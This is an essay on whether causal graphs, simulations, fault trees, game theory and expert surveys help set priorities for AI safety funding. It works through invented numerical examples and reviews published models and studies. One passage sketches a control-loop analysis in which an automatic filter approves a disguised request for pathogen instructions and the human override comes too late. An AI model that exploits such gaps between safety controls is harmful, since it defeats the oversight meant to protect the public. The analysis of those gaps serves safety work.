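In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues describe a model of this kind for AI governance. Its lowest layer contains the technical and commercial forces that drive AI development. These produce present harms and fears about future ones, which lead to a political response, and the resulting regulation slows development. The model has several other loops. In one, AI capabilities speed up their own development, and in another, AI revenue pays for lobbying against a pause. The team began with plain-English stories about feedback and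 included a node only if it helped to complete a loop in one of them.

The clearest result comes from a smaller model, in which a capacity drives its own growth and a limiter grows in response to the gap between them. The outcome depends on how quickly the gap turns into growth of the limiter, divided by the rate at which the capacity accelerates. If this ratio is below 1, capacity grows exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows linearly, and above 1 it eventually levels off.

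A simple pair of equations behaves in the same way:

growth of capacity = a × gap

growth of limiter = k × gap

The gap grows at the rate a − k, so it widens if k is smaller than a and closes if k is larger. If k is larger, and capacity starts at 1 and the limiter at 0, capacity levels off at 1 + 1 ÷ (k/a − 1). That level is 2 when k/a is 2, but 11 when k/a is 1.1. If capacity became dangerous at, say, 5, regulation could therefore close the gap in the long run but still be too late to keep capacity below that level.

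The full model has many steps between a harm and a law, and *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* stresses that some of the signal is lost or delayed at each one. In an invented example where each of five steps passes on 70 per cent of the signal, only 17 per cent reaches the end. If one of those steps instead amplified the signal by half, perhaps because the public saw an incident as a sign of worse to come, 36 per cent would reach the end. The team concludes that transparency laws that look weak could matter a lot if they shorten the response to future incidents.

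That is plausible, but the simulation isn't strong evidence for it. The team hasn't yet done a sensitivity analysis, citing limited time and tools. It also checks the model against its own sense of what is plausible, and reconsiders the logic when an outcome looks wrong. This can catch mistakes, but it makes the output less useful as independent support for what the team already believed. Public anger also tends to follow occasional headline disasters, which the model replaces with a smooth "incident rate".

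Critics also accuse such models of false precision, but the team reports that when it had to make each assumption exact enough to use in a calculation, it found gaps it hadn't noticed. Both can be true, because people who build a model learn about weaknesses that aren't visible in the final curve. The team values the diagram more than the output and hopes the model will mainly help people learn about the subject.

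### Accidents without a broken part

Some safety engineers have a deeper objection, that accidents often aren't chains of failures. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the field of system safety, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so checking the parts separately can't establish it.

The evaluator in the example could test a model thoroughly and find nothing dangerous. The developer could then connect the model to the web, as it had always planned, and release it, and the model with web access could cause serious damage. Anyone looking for a part that failed would find none, because the evaluator tested what it received and the developer released a tested model. The graph would show a low risk because the testing was thorough.

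Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's view to AI. He criticizes the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies, but welcomes its brief support for system safety. He thinks people confuse AI safety with model reliability. Operators, managers, licensing and the law also affect whether a reliable model does harm. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay that shares its title with a book by Leveson, uses the same idea to make sense of "loss of control", a phrase its author finds slippery.

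Interactions between AI systems may produce such accidents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents Agentology, a graphical language for drawing these interactions. The paper describes an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power, and identifies patterns such as herding, where many agents make the same move at once, and collusion that nobody arranged. In a second scenario, about social welfare, interacting systems could end up scoring citizens although no one set out to build a scoring system. These scenarios are exploratory, so they show what could happen but not how often.

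Herding, in which many actors react the same way at once, is hard to represent with ordinary arrows. One home battery that charges when power is cheap does no harm, so an arrow from it to a blackout would add almost no information. But a hundred thousand batteries that start charging in the same minute could overload the grid. The danger comes from the timing, which a graph with one node for "batteries" would not show.

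System-theoretic process analysis, a method from Leveson's school, models a system as nested control loops instead of chains of events. Analysts ask which control actions would be unsafe and when. Touzet and colleagues sketch such an analysis of a language model with an automatic filter and a team of human monitors. In their example, the filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure, the human override comes too late, and someone obtains instructions for making a new pathogen. The analysis highlights the delay between the two controls, which a list of faulty components could easily omit.

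The best defence of simpler graphs is that they answer narrower questions. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through combinations of causes. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts can use it to find the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the event. A manager who wants to know whether one person's mistake could release a dangerous model can look for a combination with only one item, and doesn't need a theory of the AI industry. Similarly, Burns says in *Validation of Causal Loop Diagrams* that a diagram meant to show where people could intervene needs little detail, while one that will become a simulation needs a great deal.

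This defence is sound as long as people don't apply the answer too broadly. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 1 per cent of launches. If the failures are independent, both fail in one launch out of 10,000. But if all the failures happen in the tenth of launches that are rushed, each safeguard fails in 10 per cent of those. Even if the failures are independent within the rushed launches, both safeguards then fail in one out of every 1,000 launches overall. A Bayesian network can represent this with an extra node for whether a launch is rushed, so the problem here is that the graph is too small. It is harder to represent managers who cut the testing budget because several years have passed without an accident, since the safeguard's success then leads to its weakening.

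Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can assess a power network from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and other parts, but that nobody can yet divide a modern AI model into such parts. They still trace paths from an AI system to possible harms, using written assumptions and broad bands for likelihood. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks. Yet they recommend causal maps and bow ties to AI companies, and give the more comprehensive control-loop method only their weaker label, "encouraged". A company can reasonably start with the simple diagram, provided somebody then asks how harm could happen even if every part worked as intended.

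### When actors respond to the intervention itself

Models with time steps and stocks can represent feedback, but they usually give each actor a fixed way of responding to events, whereas attackers adapt. As Touzet and colleagues observe, a hacker whose first 100 attempts fail will use what they learned in the next one. If every attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 9.5 per cent. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it would be 45 per cent.

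A modeller who knows how actors will react can put the reaction in the tables, as the example did by raising the probability of high pressure to 0.9. This is good enough when developers' reaction to a similar rule elsewhere has already been observed. Game theory is needed when the reaction depends on how strict the rule is and on what each actor expects the others to do.

Suppose two developers each choose whether to test thoroughly. The table gives one developer's payoff in invented units, and the other developer faces the same choice.

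| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3 | 1 |
| Developer skips tests | 4 | 2 |

Skipping tests gives a developer one unit more than testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. Suppose a government then fines developers for skipping. Both still skip if the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is 0.9 units, but both test if it is 1.1. The plus sign on the arrow from the rule to testing doesn't show that the rule only works when the expected fine exceeds one unit. A probability estimated from one version of the rule would be badly wrong for the other.

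The regulator may also react. With a fine of 4 units and inspections 30 per cent of the time, the expected fine is 1.2 and both developers comply. Seeing this, the regulator might save money by inspecting only 20 per cent of the time. The expected fine would drop to 0.8, and both developers would stop testing.

Games with two similar players are easy to solve, but the AI industry has many developers with different resources and beliefs. In a simulation, each actor can follow its own rules of behaviour and interact with the others, which suits problems like herding in the electricity market. The results depend on those rules, just as a game's solution depends on its payoffs, and companies have reasons to hide both their rules and their payoffs.

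Forecasters can sometimes estimate how rivals would react to an intervention. Koessler and Schuett report that before OpenAI launched GPT-4, forecasters working with the company predicted that a delay would reduce competitive dynamics. They also suggest asking forecasters how much difference delays of various lengths would make. The answers would give a modeller a separate estimate of rivals' reactions for each length of delay, which a single arrow from "delay" to "competitive pressure" cannot provide.

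## Do graphs lead to better priorities?

Even with a good graph and good forecasts of how developers would react to each intervention, a funder still has to choose what to pay for. That choice depends on how much each intervention would reduce the risk, what it would cost, what other people would do anyway, and how much it overlaps with other interventions, none of which the graph's links show.

### Cost and overlap in the small example

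In the four-node example, the testing rule lowers the risk of a harmful release from 10.7 to 6.8 per cent. Suppose passing and enforcing the rule costs 10 units of money. For 2 units, the funder could instead pay for a campaign that persuades developers to slow down together, which cuts the probability of high pressure from 0.6 to 0.5. The costs are invented, like the probabilities.

| Purchase | Cost | Risk afterwards | Reduction in points | Points per unit |
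|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10 | 6.82% | 3.92 | 0.39 |
| Campaign | 2 | 9.55% | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| Both | 12 | 6.15% | 4.59 | 0.38 |

The campaign does more per unit spent, but the rule does more in total, so the better purchase depends on the budget. A funder with 10 units who always bought the highest return per unit would buy the campaign first and have 8 units left, too few for the rule. Unless there was something else worth buying, the funder would end up with 1.2 points instead of 3.9.

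With 12 units the funder could have both, but together they would remove less than 5.1 points, the sum of their separate benefits. Once the rule is in force, the campaign removes only 0.7 points, because it moves a tenth of cases from high pressure, where the rule lowers the risk by 6 points, to low pressure, where the rule lowers it by only 0.8. This shift reduces the rule's benefit by 0.1 × 5.2, or about half a point.

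A ranked list with one score per intervention can't represent this, because the campaign's score depends on whether the rule exists. The graph is better here because it shows that both interventions have a path to harmful release through testing, so they may overlap. Finding out by how much requires the probability tables. Other pairs of interventions strengthen each other. For example, inspectors are no use without a rule to enforce, and a rule may not achieve much without inspectors.

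The funder also has to ask what would happen without its money. Suppose there is an even chance that the government will adopt the rule anyway. The funder's 10 units then remove 2.0 points on average, or 0.20 per unit. The campaign removes 1.2 points if the rule isn't adopted and 0.7 if it is, which averages 0.95 points, or 0.47 per unit. Per unit, the campaign now removes more than twice as many points as the rule, up from about one and a half times as many, even though the graph hasn't changed.

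### Which number is worth learning

Most of these numbers are uncertain, and a funder could pay for research before deciding. The value of information is how much the outcome improves, on average, when the funder learns something before the decision instead of after it. If no possible answer would change the decision, the value is zero.

Suppose the funder has 10 units to spend, and other projects would each remove 0.3 points per unit. It can fund the rule, which removes 3.92 points, or it can fund the campaign and spend the other 8 units on those projects, which removes 3.59 points in total (1.19 + 2.40). On current estimates, the rule is slightly better.

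Suppose the probability that developers under high pressure test thoroughly once the rule exists is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The rule would remove 2.12 points in the first case and 5.72 in the second. A funder who learned the true probability before choosing would fund the rule only in the second case, and would remove (3.59 + 5.72) ÷ 2, or 4.66 points on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.74 points. The table repeats the calculation for two other numbers, one at a time.

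| Number learned | Equally likely values | Rule removes | Campaign and other projects remove | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing under high pressure, with the rule | 0.5 or 0.9 | 2.1 or 5.7 | 3.6 either way | 0.74 |
| High pressure, before any campaign | 0.4 or 0.8 | 2.9 or 5.0 | 3.6 either way | 0.36 |
| Harmful release, tested, low pressure | 0.01 or 0.03 | 4.0 or 3.9 | 3.7 or 3.5 | 0 |

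At 0.3 points per unit, the answer about compliance would be worth up to about 2.5 units, if the funder had that money in addition to its ten units. A study that gave only a rough answer would be worth less. Learning the last number is worth nothing to this funder because the rule is the best choice at both values.

These values apply only to this decision. If the other projects removed only 0.1 points per unit, the campaign and those projects together would remove 2.0 points. The rule would then be the better choice even with poor compliance, and the study of compliance would also have no value. So a graph can't have a permanent list of its most important uncertainties.

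A funder may also distrust averages built on guesses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great and harms are hard to quantify. One alternative they describe is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks to test each option against many plausible futures. In the table, the rule removes only 2.1 points in its worst case, while the campaign and the other projects always remove at least 3.5. A cautious funder could reasonably prefer them, even though the rule is better on average. Ziosi and colleagues add that whether such methods suit the most advanced AI is still largely untested.

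### Returns that a language model supplied

The Longterm Wiki assigns returns to interventions as well as drawing links. Its *Worldview-Intervention Mapping*, as of February 2026, groups people by their beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and whether companies and countries can coordinate. It then ranks interventions for each group. It puts the return on campaigning for a pause at "10x+ if successful" for people who expect powerful AI soon and think the safety problem is hard, and at 1x or below zero for people with moderate views.

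The idea behind the page is good. Two donors who agree on every arrow in a graph should often fund different things if they disagree about timing, and a table that connects beliefs to choices could help them find the source of their disagreement. The numbers are harder to defend. The page gives no baseline for the multiples, and a return "if successful" has to be multiplied by the chance of success to get an expected return, so 10x with a one-in-ten chance is only 1x. The labels don't match the multiples either, since interpretability research is "High" at 4x for one set of beliefs and "Medium" at 5x for another.

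The page's advice doesn't follow from its own matrix. If a donor thinks the matrix's four combinations of beliefs are equally likely, safety standards inside AI companies have the highest average return, 6.25x, although the matrix never gives them its top label. But the page suggests that donors evenly split on timing hedge with compute governance (controls on the chips used to train AI), which averages 4.5x, and field-building (recruiting and training people), which averages 5x. Dividing money equally between those two returns more than company standards under only one of the four combinations. Diminishing returns might justify the advice, but the page doesn't make that argument.

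Its headline claim is that people who work on things that don't fit their beliefs may waste 20 to 50 per cent of the field's resources. The table of common mismatches supports a lower figure. In the table, 25 per cent of junior researchers lose a factor of three to five in effectiveness, which would waste 17 to 20 per cent of junior effort. The same calculation gives 8 to 10 per cent for technical researchers and about 8 per cent for policy researchers. If each person belongs to one of these groups, the overall share wasted across the three can't exceed 20 per cent. There may be other mismatches that the table doesn't list.

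Tracing the inputs doesn't help much, because the page attributes the mismatches to forum surveys and careers advice without showing how either leads to a figure like 25 per cent. The wiki automatically scores the page's citations 0 out of 3. The page also lists as open questions how beliefs are distributed among researchers and how much mismatches reduce effectiveness, yet it gives numbers for both. Gooen's warning that an uncited percentage may be Claude's guess seems to apply here.

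The same page also summarises related models, and these summaries recommend moving money. One describes an intervention effectiveness matrix, which scores more than 15 interventions against specific risks, and reports a "critical misallocation". It says that 40 per cent of funding in 2024, or more than $400 million, went to methods based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. That implies a total of about $1 billion. Another summary puts current funding at about $500 million a year and recommends raising it to between $2 billion and $5 billion. The two summaries may define AI safety funding differently, but neither gives a definition. Without one, a donor can't judge whether 40 per cent is too high.

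A third summary, of a portfolio analysis, recommends spending 40 to 70 per cent on misalignment, 15 to 35 per cent on misuse and 10 to 25 per cent on structural risks. Two donors could follow this advice even if one spent almost twice as much of its budget on misalignment as the other. All of these recommendations are best treated as machine-generated drafts. They also have little to do with the wiki's graph. The page does not derive the multiples from links between entities, so correcting every link would not change the multiples.

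### Asking experts to rank the risks

The best-documented ranking comes from MIT and uses a list instead of a graph. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophe, meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide, within five years.

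Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table shows four of the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
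|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Dangerous capabilities rank first by chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics rank first by the share of risk that mitigation removes. Neither ranking shows where effort would achieve most. The researchers suggest three possible explanations for the larger absolute reductions: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or a risk that starts higher may have more room to fall. The researchers also kept the second scenario short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined different policies.

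Nobody asked the experts which mitigations would work or what they would cost, and the paper acknowledges that its priorities reflect perceived danger, not costs and benefits. Spending in proportion to danger, which is roughly what the paper describes the international risk management standard ISO 31000 as advising, can waste money. Suppose one risk has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe that no available project can change, and another has a 10 per cent chance that a cheap project would halve. Proportional spending would put two thirds of the money into the first risk, where it would achieve nothing.

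There are also reasons to be cautious about the experts' probabilities. People rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. When everyone instead chose three top concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The five most severe risks were nearly tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

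A list that scores risks separately also misses the effects of one risk on others, which a causal graph could help show. The study ranks competitive dynamics beside risks that racing may help cause, so less racing might reduce several of them. The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding the 24 probabilities would count overlapping disasters more than once. To work out the benefit of reducing racing, someone would have to draw the arrows from it to the other risks and estimate their strength.

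Experts in the study also judged who should act, giving most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable. This may help a campaigner decide whom to approach. A funder mainly needs to know who is able to act, but "responsible" combined that with having a duty to act and having helped to cause the harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the results to call for stronger mitigations, enforceable rules and more international coordination. It doesn't report a budget or law that the ranking has changed, though the study is only a few months old.

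*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) comes closer to what a funder needs because its experts assessed measures rather than risks. They could mark a measure as not yet technically feasible, and the study lists eight priorities for AI companies, based partly on how often experts selected them. But a feasible measure may still be expensive, and companies may pay for a widely selected measure without a donor's help.

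### Matching problems to actors

Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed the open problems without ranking them. For each problem, they identified the type of difficulty and the actors best placed to work on it. A problem may lack scientific consensus, conflict with established ways of managing risk, or have an accepted answer that nobody implements properly. These difficulties call for different kinds of help. Funding more research makes sense when scientists disagree, but a regulator with enforcement powers may achieve more when companies neglect an agreed practice.

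The result is close to a graph in which links join problems to actors, but counting the links can mislead. AI developers appear in six of the first seven problems, partly because the review focuses on what organisations that develop and deploy AI can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that counting the problems can mislead too, since an area may have few listed problems because people don't yet understand it well enough to say what is wrong.

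Some of the matches are also too broad to guide a grant. For the question of where one company's responsibility ends when it builds on another's model, the review names regulators, developers at both ends of the supply chain, supply-chain experts and standards bodies, which is nearly everyone involved. The review aims to reduce duplicated work, and it has an online repository that its creators can update. They could make it more useful for setting priorities by recording who has taken up each problem. There is no public sign yet that a funder or regulator has chosen a project because of the list.

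### A ranking without a graph

Michael Dickens took a different approach when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked him to look for neglected projects across AI safety. In a three-month review, he narrowed the field to two areas before comparing any projects. The areas were advocacy about existential risk from AI and work to make advanced AI go well for animals. From these he picked four top projects, in no particular order: talking to policymakers, drafting legislation, pressing companies to train models that treat animals better, and planning for animal welfare after AI has transformed society.

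His case for advocacy rests mostly on what other people already do. He argues that companies and charities spend much more on technical research than on policy, and that policy work has many more researchers than advocates. For the second claim, he cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three governance researchers for every advocate. He admits that he did not seriously try to measure the balance between research and policy work as a whole. He also thinks research produces benefits too slowly if transformative AI may arrive soon. He reasons about causal paths in prose rather than in a graph, arguing that a good policy proposal should have a plausible path from becoming law to human survival.

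The argument for funding work on animal welfare can be checked with simple arithmetic. Dickens supposes there is a 20 per cent chance that AI which serves humans well will still be bad for animals, and that returns fall in proportion to the money already invested. The review's summary puts work on animals at less than 5 per cent of AI safety resources. If animal welfare and extinction were equally important apart from that 20 per cent, another dollar for animals would do at least 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or four times, as much good. But Dickens thinks the animal problem is probably less important. If it were a quarter as important, the advantage at 5 per cent would disappear. A donor's choice therefore depends more on how they compare the importance of the two problems than on any arrow a graph could add.

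A graph could still have helped with overlap. Dickens regards policy research as a necessary step before advocacy, so the value of each depends on how much there is of the other. Three researchers per advocate may be too many, or about right if several people are needed to design a law that one person can promote. A diagram of the steps would make it harder to overlook the question of the right ratio, though it wouldn't answer it.

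Starting with two areas saved time, but it meant that Dickens didn't investigate technical alignment. He doubts that he would have recommended any project in that area even if he had, partly because he has less expertise there. The review therefore can't show that advocacy is better than the best technical project. A graph of the whole field would have included the technical projects, although dividing three months among 34 areas would have left less than three days for each.

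None of these attempts seems to have a publicly documented case of a funder making a different grant because of it, let alone a grant that turned out better. Funders don't always publish their reasons, so there may be unreported cases.

### Experiments on diagrams and judgement

Psychologists have tested whether diagrams improve reasoning, though not on decisions about AI safety. The most relevant trials tested BARD, software that small groups use to build a Bayesian network together. The US government funded its development to help intelligence analysts, who often make mistakes with probabilities.

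In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, they worked on three problems that tested probabilistic reasoning. The teams' average scores were 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations above those of the individuals, depending on the problem. If the individuals' scores followed a bell curve, an advantage of 1.4 standard deviations would put the average team above about 92 per cent of them.

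The comparison can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of working in a group, because the teams had both. An earlier trial by Cruz and colleagues compared individuals who used BARD to build networks with individuals who didn't, and found a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, so the networks probably helped even without a group. But the BARD team wrote the problems and included enough information to work out a right answer. Someone choosing between AI safety grants has no such answer to find, and must first decide which causes belong in the network.

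Research on argument maps, which show how reasons support or oppose a conclusion, is more mixed. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen et al., 2018) studied students who spent a university seminar mapping philosophical arguments. Their logical reasoning improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of comparison students. However, the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the students had months of practice and feedback.

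Most funders would read a graph that somebody else had made, but they may improve their judgement more by spending an afternoon drawing a rough one themselves. In a 2010 experiment by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, about 400 students read the same argument either as a map or as text. Those who read the map remembered more of the argument but didn't understand it better. Building a model did help the team that simulated a pause in AI development, which found gaps in its thinking while turning assumptions into calculations.

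There doesn't seem to be any published experiment on whether graphs improve AI safety funding decisions.

### A test with funders

Researchers could test whether graphs lead to better priorities by writing a set of fictional funding cases, each with a hidden model that determines what every intervention would achieve. They would randomly give some grantmakers a causal graph and others a text with the same facts, estimates and warnings. A third group could build its own graph from the text. Each grantmaker would allocate the same budget, and the researchers would calculate how much risk each set of grants removed in the hidden model.

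The cases should include some in which a graph is likely to mislead, either because the node with the most links has little influence or because the builder left out an arrow showing that a rule raises competitive pressure. Others should include overlapping interventions, where a graph should be most likely to help. If people with graphs handled overlap better but also gave too much money to well-connected nodes, designers could keep the paths and remove the rankings.

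AI safety may have too few experienced grantmakers willing to take part in a simple trial, which would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Researchers could instead give each grantmaker several cases, some with graphs and some with text, in random order. This needs fewer people because it compares each grantmaker with themselves, but what they learn from a graph may affect how they handle later text cases.

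Fictional cases would test judgement only in worlds that somebody had already modelled, so a second stage could use real grant applications. Funders who handle similar grants would receive either a graph or a text. Before seeing the funders' decisions, the researchers would choose outcomes to check two years later, such as whether a developer adopted the tests that a project promoted. Reviewers who didn't know which funders had used graphs would judge how much each grant had contributed to these outcomes.

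A graph could be worth paying for even if it improved grantmaking only slightly. If a funder spends $10 million a year on grants and a graph costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, the graph pays for itself by making the grants about 2 per cent more effective. A trial with a few dozen grantmakers couldn't detect a gain that small, so a negative result would rule out only large benefits.
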